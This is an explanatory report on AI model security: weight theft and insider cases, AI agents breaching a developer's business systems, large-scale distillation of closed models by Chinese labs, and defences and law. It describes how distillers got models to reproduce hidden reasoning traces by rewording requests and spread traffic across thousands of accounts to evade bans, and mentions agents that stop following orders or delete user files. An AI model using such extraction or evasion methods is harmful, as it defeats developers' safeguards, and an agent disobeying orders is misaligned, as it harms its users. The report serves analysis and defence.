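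Anthropic's description of its defences roughly fits that picture. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data. The standard was designed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic's account of what its defences are meant to do is weaker evidence than an outside test of whether they work.

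According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to make the highest level, SL5, practical and wants to turn it into a standard that companies can adopt. The newsletter also describes laboratory security teams as wanting better protection but trying not to slow development. RAND expected this conflict. The measures that would reduce productivity most were also the ones its experts disputed most.

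RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data centre design for running models under very strict protection. The design splits the centre into separate zones and connects them partly through data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. According to the paper, such a centre could be built today with proven technology. But its software is fixed, its connections are few and hardly anyone may enter, so the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit a government agency that runs one model for a few purposes, but would be of little use to a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks.

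### Insiders and intruders

The best-documented security cases at American AI companies since the Miqu leak have involved documents, conversations, code and business records. There is no public evidence that anyone took model weights in any of the four cases described below.

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, began founding another, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network hardware and the software that joins thousands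 of chips into one supercomputer. They contained no models, but they would help someone build the infrastructure to train them.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Ding's links were to Chinese companies, which the law does not treat as part of the state. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft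 Trial*.

Each theft conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and on an investment firm, MiraclePlus, and three entities connected with it. A January 2023 law requires such sanctions against foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the government could act without proving espionage (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved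 in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter. OpenAI staff found the recorder, whose contents were encrypted, on 30 September, and the company estimates that it had been there for about two days. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The charge was brought by criminal complaint, and the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording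 device in executive meeting room* (2026).

The same month, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed contact and account details of some customers, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The intrusion is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, because a well-run developer keeps them on separate systems, but it shows how fast automated attackers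 can get through a supplier's product.

In March 2026, Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code was part of the product around the model, so people who downloaded it could study how the tool works but still had to get the model's answers from Anthropic.

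*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to the methods behind a model and found that methods are much harder to protect than weights. A developer can lock weights in a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff, and a valuable one may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation. A hidden microphone or a glance at a screen can therefore be enough to steal a method, though either would be only a minor step in stealing weights. The experts consulted for the study considered human sources the most serious threat, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. Caps on outgoing data do little to protect methods, because two thousand pages of text would fit easily within a daily allowance of 10 gigabytes.

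### What a thief gains

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can use it at once. RAND lists only two other requirements, computing power and knowledge of the network's design, and thinks a thief might infer the design from the weights. Like someone who downloads published weights, the thief avoids the training costs and can remove the model's refusals without the developer seeing. For a group planning cyberattacks, being able to do this could matter more than the money saved.

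A potential buyer of stolen weights could legally download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind, often with its refusals already removed. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives this as one reason to doubt that stolen weights would sell for much, even though a state might in theory pay $100 million or more. Theft makes most sense for a buyer who needs the newest abilities during those few months, for example to find software flaws before defenders do.

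Selling access to the stolen model would be a poor business. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Offering the model publicly would also reveal the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious service. A state with a stolen model would therefore have good reason to keep it for its own analysts and hackers. One server might be enough for a small team, but monitoring a whole population would take far more hardware.

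The weights also don't contain most of the know-how for making the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of such methods could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computation. It could also use the methods in every model it trained afterwards, whereas newer models would overtake stolen weights. The distinction may be less sharp in practice because, as Banerjee notes, an intruder who reached the weights would probably have picked up many of the methods on the way.

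The case for strong protection is clearest for a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. There may be no open-weight equivalent yet, and a thief might get the model months before any customer. Banerjee imagines a future model that speeds up AI research fivefold. A country that was behind could steal it and use it to develop a successor, so it would matter less that the stolen copy would soon be out of date. The country would still need chips to run the experiments the model proposed, and a shortage would reduce the gain. It might also get only one chance to steal a model, since a developer that discovered the theft would tighten its security. But Banerjee suspects that security is so difficult that a capable attacker would get several chances.

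## Training a rival model on another model's answers

A company can copy a closed model's abilities without breaking into the developer's network by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation. It needs only customer accounts and the answers to a very large number of questions. Developers openly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 American companies and government agencies accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission.

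### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* describes how to transfer the ability of a large model, or of several models working together, to one small enough to serve many users. The method uses the fact that a trained model gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to make that mistake than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. A student model that learns these small probabilities learns something about how the teacher model generalises.

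Suppose a language model has to continue "He drank his coffee from a" and knows only three words. It first computes a raw score, v, for each word, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, or "softens" them.

| Word | Teacher's score | Right answer only | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 3 |
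| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 6 | 100% | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| mug | 3 | 0% | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| boot | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The student computes its own probabilities, q, at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets, which is lowest when they match:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose two student models both give "cup" a probability of 66.5%. The first gives "mug" 24.5% and "boot" 9.0%, like the teacher, while the second gives "mug" 9.0% and "boot" 24.5%. If they are trained on the right answer alone, both have a loss of 0.41, because only the probability of "cup" counts. Measured against the teacher's softened probabilities, the first student's loss is 0.83 and the second's is 0.99, so training pushes the second to learn that people drink from mugs more often than from boots.

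*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that softening the teacher's probabilities helps because trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, and probabilities close to zero have almost no effect on the loss. When the right answers are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second, lower-weighted term, the ordinary cross-entropy with the right answer at a temperature (T) of 1. They also multiply the first term by T², since its gradients would otherwise shrink as the temperature rises. Once trained, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

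"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then repeated this training with every 3 removed from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected one number that had made it too reluctant to answer "3". It had learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

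### Learning from text alone

Someone who distils a competitor's closed model usually can't see these probabilities. The service uses them to pick each word but sends back only the text, so the customer in the example sees "cup" about 95 times in 100 and "boot" perhaps once in 400. The student learns to predict the teacher's words through ordinary next-token training. Over enough answers, the word frequencies approach the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, so the student can still learn them, but it needs many more examples.

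The distiller collects prompts in areas where its own model, the student, is weak, and sends them to the teacher. It checks the answers, for instance by running any code they contain, throws out the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Reinforcement learning often follows, and the teacher can help with this too by inventing tasks or grading the student's attempts. A distiller can therefore gain a good deal from a teacher even if the student never copies the teacher's answers.

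Distillation uses little text compared with pre-training. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, 150 million answers contain 150 billion tokens, about 1.4% of what the developers of the Japanese LLM-jp-4 model used to pre-train a network with only 8 billion weights. A student model needs broad knowledge before it can learn from the answers, so distillation replaces part of post-training, and the distiller still has to pay for the rest of the training, including pre-training.

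### What reasoning traces add

The answer to a hard problem may be a single number or a few changed lines of code, and a student model learns little from that about how to solve the problem. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, contains the intermediate steps, including failed attempts and corrections. A student trained on traces practises predicting each step.

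Anthropic trained some student models on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and others only on summaries of the traces. Those trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summaries, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security and also found that models learned more from exact traces than from high-level summaries.

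Both companies therefore withhold the raw traces from customers. Claude's service returns a coded reference that it can use to look up the trace when the conversation continues. Distillers have tried to make the model write the trace out again, for example by asking it to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which began in early July 2026. The operators worded their requests so that the model reproduced the protected text. They did not break any encryption or get into a database.

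Better reasoning also helps on subjects that the harvested answers barely cover. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contained little about either, much as Hinton's student learned about 3s. The distilled model does not get the teacher's filters, and answers to coding questions contain few refusals for it to imitate.

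### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the traffic through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

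The numbers had grown considerably by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
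| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count; ran a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | not named | no count; bought users' conversations with Claude |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, over periods of different lengths. Some of these exchanges had uses other than providing answers for a student model to imitate. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested, and several laboratories had Claude grade answers or write training tasks.

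Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude, showed customers Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and kept conversations for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. In one of them, a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army asked for an analysis of surveillance records on one person. If Anthropic's account is right, anyone who tested these companies' models through their online services may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights, such as those CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, avoid this problem.

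As background to GLM-5.3's skill at hacking, the report says that before the model's release, Z.ai's researchers built security puzzles from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable 5. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results but did not stop the campaign. The researchers turned to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says the researchers chose these two models because their safeguards were weaker than Fable's.

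Buying this much text costs far less than developing a model. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, the total would be under $4 million. Answers ten times as long would cost about $38 million. Long prompts would raise the total, while shared subscriptions and stolen payment cards would lower it.

### Checking the government's version

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Five of the six also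 appear in Anthropic's September report, but the two accounts are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Of the models on the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o certainly existed by then. Claude 3.7 came out later, in February 2025, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* dates from the end of September.

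Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 on 28 May, so answers from Claude 3.7 or the early Gemini 2.5 models could have gone into those updates. Sonnet 4 is unlikely to have contributed, since it came out only six days before the new R1. DeepSeek then moved its reasoning work into the V3 line, releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The newest American models on the list could have contributed to these releases but not to any version of R1, and Sonnet 4.5 did not yet exist in mid-2025. The agencies most likely merged evidence about several DeepSeek models under the two best-known names.

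Anthropic has separate evidence that DeepSeek ran such campaigns, so this error does not refute that accusation. But it weakens the idea that DeepSeek built the first R1 by copying the reasoning of American models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not write the long reasoning traces that R1 became famous for, and the list does not include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that came before R1.

Other entries deserve caution too. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report from the same month says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models. The only attempt on Fable that the report describes is a failed one by Z.ai.

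### Replies, and how much distillation explains

China responded to the September accusations by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when DeepSeek's paper on R1 was published in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the base model's pre-training data, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. That response covers only pre-training on OpenAI's outputs and does not address the 2026 claims about Claude.

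The accused companies can also point to common practice. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning was built on Google's Gemini. American developers also trained their models on an enormous amount of other people's writing, mostly without asking. These facts weaken the claim that learning from a competitor's output is wrong in itself, though they don't excuse using stolen payment cards or passing customers' private data to another company.

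Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on it. The agencies inferred its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a laboratory can send millions of requests and gain only a small improvement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer because it supports limits on chip exports to China, and Chinese progress is weaker evidence that those limits have failed if it depends on American models.

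The timing gives a rough check on how much distillation helped Chinese models catch up. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before the campaigns alleged by the agencies, or just as they began, and the gap grew during the first year of alleged large-scale extraction. This evidence is far from conclusive, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and American progress may have sped up for other reasons. SCSP also credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores can't separate these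 from the effects of distillation.

The evidence best supports the view that distillation cheaply improves a capable laboratory's model in particular skills, such as coding and using software tools, and saves the laboratory some of the research needed to find good training tasks. The laboratory still needs a base model, chips and engineering, and distillation works only while someone else's better model is available to copy.

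### Defences

Developers can't identify distillation from a single request, because a prompt asking for careful data analysis looks ordinary until tens of thousands of near copies arrive from hundreds of accounts. They therefore look for patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, shared payment methods, and heavy traffic on a few valuable skills. Banning only some of an organisation's accounts achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to an organisation before acting against all of them together, and it can require customers it suspects to prove their identity.

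The three agencies also recommend that companies share evidence, because a distiller may spread its requests over several developers, cloud services and resellers, so that no single company sees the whole campaign. They also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected, since they would have no sign that their answers had become worse. By contrast, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Fable 5 at launch passed requests flagged as distillation to a weaker model and told the user.

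Most of the work in autumn 2026 went into protecting the models' reasoning. Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to get a model to reveal its reasoning, and trained classifiers to catch attempts to extract it. OpenAI now drops the stored reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and scans the instructions its models send to other software for reasoning. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's own simulated attacks extracted reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

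Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" from actual traffic that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, of which distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It does not measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. The starting volume was also very high. If the same percentages applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, and the upper figure is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February.

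It is also unclear how much a distiller loses without the exact traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of defences stop too early, right after the student has learned from the teacher's text. When they trained students further with reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective failed. Material easily obtained from current services improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. However, in OpenAI's comparison, which also included some reinforcement learning that its report called lightweight, the exact traces kept their advantage. The difference may come from how much further training the students got, or from how detailed the substitute text was. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for a distiller to reconstruct approximate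 traces, and they see more promise in defences that consider many requests together.

Resold conversations are even harder to stop. A programmer who uses Claude through a reseller behaves like any other customer, and the reseller can store the conversations and sell them later. Martindale calls this route elusive compared with direct attacks, and SenseTime's purchases show that there is a market for these conversations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) had already concluded in July that the United States would not win this contest.

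### What honest users pay

Some programs legitimately edit a conversation partway through, for instance to shorten a long history or change the available tools, and Anthropic warned developers that they might need to adjust such programs. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in 1,000, according to 许. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. A company that sends a million legitimate requests a month could still have several hundred blocked and have to pay for them.

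O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning tokens and need to see them to supervise automated agents, because the trace often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its orders. A summary may omit that sign. The developer can still monitor the full trace, but customers have to rely on the developer to notice if an agent is about to delete their files.

Blocking distillers also costs developers revenue. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. Distillers are paying customers until someone bans them, so a developer that does nothing earns more in the short run and may also gain the distillers its competitors turn away. Anthropic used this argument to urge other companies to adopt similar measures.

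### The legal position

Training a rival model on Claude's answers most plainly violates a contract, since Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models (company statement quoted in Willison, 2026). In February, Anthropic accused the laboratories of violating those terms and its regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) described this more broadly as an accusation of breaking corporate law, and Variant's *License to Distill* read it as a claim that distilling a competitor's model is illegal. A contract binds only those who accept it, so it gives the developer little legal power over a laboratory that buys old conversations from a reseller.

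Trade-secret law might give developers broader protection. American federal law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, which favours a rival who merely reads a model's answers. But it also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, so the developer has a better case if the rival used false identities to extract hidden reasoning. Copyright offers less protection, because American law requires a human author and a model wrote the answers. Using stolen payment cards or access keys is a crime whatever the thief does with the answers. In all these cases, an American court would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company whose staff and assets are in China.

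## How long others take to match a withheld model

A developer that protects its weights and prevents distillation can still lose its lead, because a competitor can independently build an equally capable model. When that happens, the developer usually has nobody to sue. Withholding a model therefore gains only the time competitors need to catch up, and several groups have tried to measure that time.

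### What rebuilding takes

A team that wants to rebuild a model needs chips, data, a method, people who have trained large models, and a reason to believe the effort will succeed.

Chips are the scarcest input. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has 72% of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022 and China has about 10%. The capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, so a company that stops buying chips soon falls behind. Epoch AI calls most Chinese and open-weight developers "compute-poor". They can run fewer experiments than the leaders, so they learn more slowly which ideas work.

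Training data is easier to get for some skills than for others. Anyone can collect text from the web, but reinforcement learning also needs tasks with answers that a computer can check. Interconnects predicts that open-weight models will stay closest to the leaders in coding, because public code is plentiful and tests can check programs automatically. In subjects where a computer can't check the answers, developers have to pay experts to write and grade examples.

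Papers leave out most of the know-how, so a team also needs people with experience. Proof that an approach works saves the team from using its chips to test dozens of others, and a competitor's product launch provides that proof even if the competitor publishes nothing about its methods.

### GPT-3 and its imitators, 2020–2022

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in a detailed paper but did not release the weights. Independent researchers had already replicated its predecessor, GPT-2. In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how long others took to replicate GPT-3 and what slowed them down.

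Cottier defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense language model trained with at least roughly as much computation as GPT-3. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. He built a database of such models and wrote case studies of nine, including GPT-3. He looked at the spread of code, datasets and ideas as well as finished models.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. It was finished in May 2022 and was about as good as the original. The report counts OPT-175B as open-sourced, although Meta gave the weights of this largest version only to researchers who applied for them.

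DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not announce it for another year, so public announcements made OpenAI's lead look like about 18 months instead of seven.

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months, or 1.4 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 per hour would cost about $2.9 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few organisations had that many chips in one place, and Cottier concluded that access to computing power had held back imitators most, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. Meta's team needed those skills to keep the run going, restarting it by hand at least 35 times after hardware failures. Meta published the run's logbook, which gave others access to some of its previously unwritten know-how.

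Publication sped up the spread of models like GPT-3. OpenAI's paper described the network's design and, more importantly, showed how much a model could gain from size alone. Cottier counted publicity about GPT-3's abilities, donated computing time and free software for training large models among the main factors that sped up the spread. Each published tool, dataset or smaller model also made the next attempt easier, which he called a diffusion cascade.

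Before Meta released OPT-175B, organisations that had a GPT-3-like model had mostly arrived at it through their own research. Afterwards, the easiest way to get one was to obtain Meta's. Once one well-funded organisation has rebuilt a model and shared the weights, nobody else has to repeat the work, so the date of the first open-weight match matters more than the average competitor's progress.

Nine models from one period are a small sample, and Cottier expected some of his conclusions not to hold for later models. The delays have since become much shorter.

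### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more of this training and more time to reason. OpenAI kept the details of the method secret and hid the raw reasoning traces from customers.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, with a paper explaining the method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview of o1. Raschka (2026) also gets 130 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by counting back from R1's release to the first closed model with an equal or better score on a benchmark index. The delay was 46 days counted from the finished o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Epoch AI wrote at the time that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

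At its core, the method was simple: DeepSeek gave its base model, V3, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. Over thousands of training steps, the model learned to write longer reasoning and to go back over its mistakes. A first version, R1-Zero, learned this without any examples of reasoning to imitate. So a capable team could work out the approach OpenAI had kept secret once it knew that something like it worked.

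But DeepSeek had already done some of the work when o1 appeared in September 2024. It had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 seven months earlier, and it was training V3. The 130 days are how long a prepared competitor needed to finish, and an unprepared one would have taken longer. V3 may also have learned from answers from OpenAI's models that were on the web.

### The access effect and the performance effect

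Even without leaks or copying, training a model with a given ability becomes cheaper each year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model with that ability. The performance effect is that every actor can get more ability for the same money, and the actors with the most money use this to reach levels that nobody has reached before.

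If the cost of a given ability falls by a constant factor k each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / kᵗ

where C₀ is the cost at the start. Someone with a smaller budget B can afford it after

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln k

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance is estimated to have halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a 2.8-fold drop each year. If that pace has continued, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two years, before any savings from cheaper chips. A company with $10 million could afford it after 2.2 years.

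The cost of using a model of a given ability has fallen much faster. Roodman estimates a k of 13 for the period since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $7.70 after a year and 59 cents after two.

| Budget as a share of today's cost | Wait to train an equal model (k = 2.8) | Wait to use an equal model (k = 13) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 8 months | 3 months |
| One tenth | 27 months | 11 months |
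| One hundredth | 53 months | 22 months |
| One thousandth | 80 months | 32 months |

GPT-3 shows how large the access effect can be. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which only a handful of companies could manage in 2020. By 2026 the Japanese LLM-jp project was using more than that to train a model with 8 billion weights. Smaller models also widen access. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

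In the 40 months after GPT-4's release, the leading developers increased spending on their largest training runs about tenfold. If methods kept improving at the same rate, each dollar also bought about 32 times as much effective computation, so the leader's total grew about 320-fold. A developer that had kept to GPT-4's budget would have had only the 32-fold gain.

Which effect matters more depends on the danger. If a model only has to reach a certain level of skill to do serious harm, the access effect eventually lets almost everyone obtain one, however far ahead the leaders are. If an attacker needs a better model than the defender has, the leaders' advantage gives some protection. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest investors to discover dangerous abilities first, which would give governments some warning and time to prepare defences.

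Competitors catch up faster in practice than the formula predicts. At k = 2.8, four months of progress reduces the required computation by only 29%, and a company with a tenth of the leader's budget should be more than two years behind. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on a general index in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Progress at the historical rate would account for a factor of only about 1.6 over that period.

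Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and a large error in it would leave less to explain. If the figure is roughly right, Moonshot must have used an unusually efficient design, borrowed the leaders' methods or their models' answers, or trained its model to do especially well on the kinds of task the index measures. It may have done all three.

### Counting the months

One model can be "four months behind" another in more than one sense. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present ability, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present ability. Most published figures are backward-looking because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs that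 forecast.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the open-weight frontier was 93 days behind.

Raschka's figures for other models at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026. They show no steady trend. The best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American programme to compete with Chinese weights would have to catch up.

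Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. For the first five months of 2026 it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. Eight points is also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The frontier moves in jumps, so the same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time.

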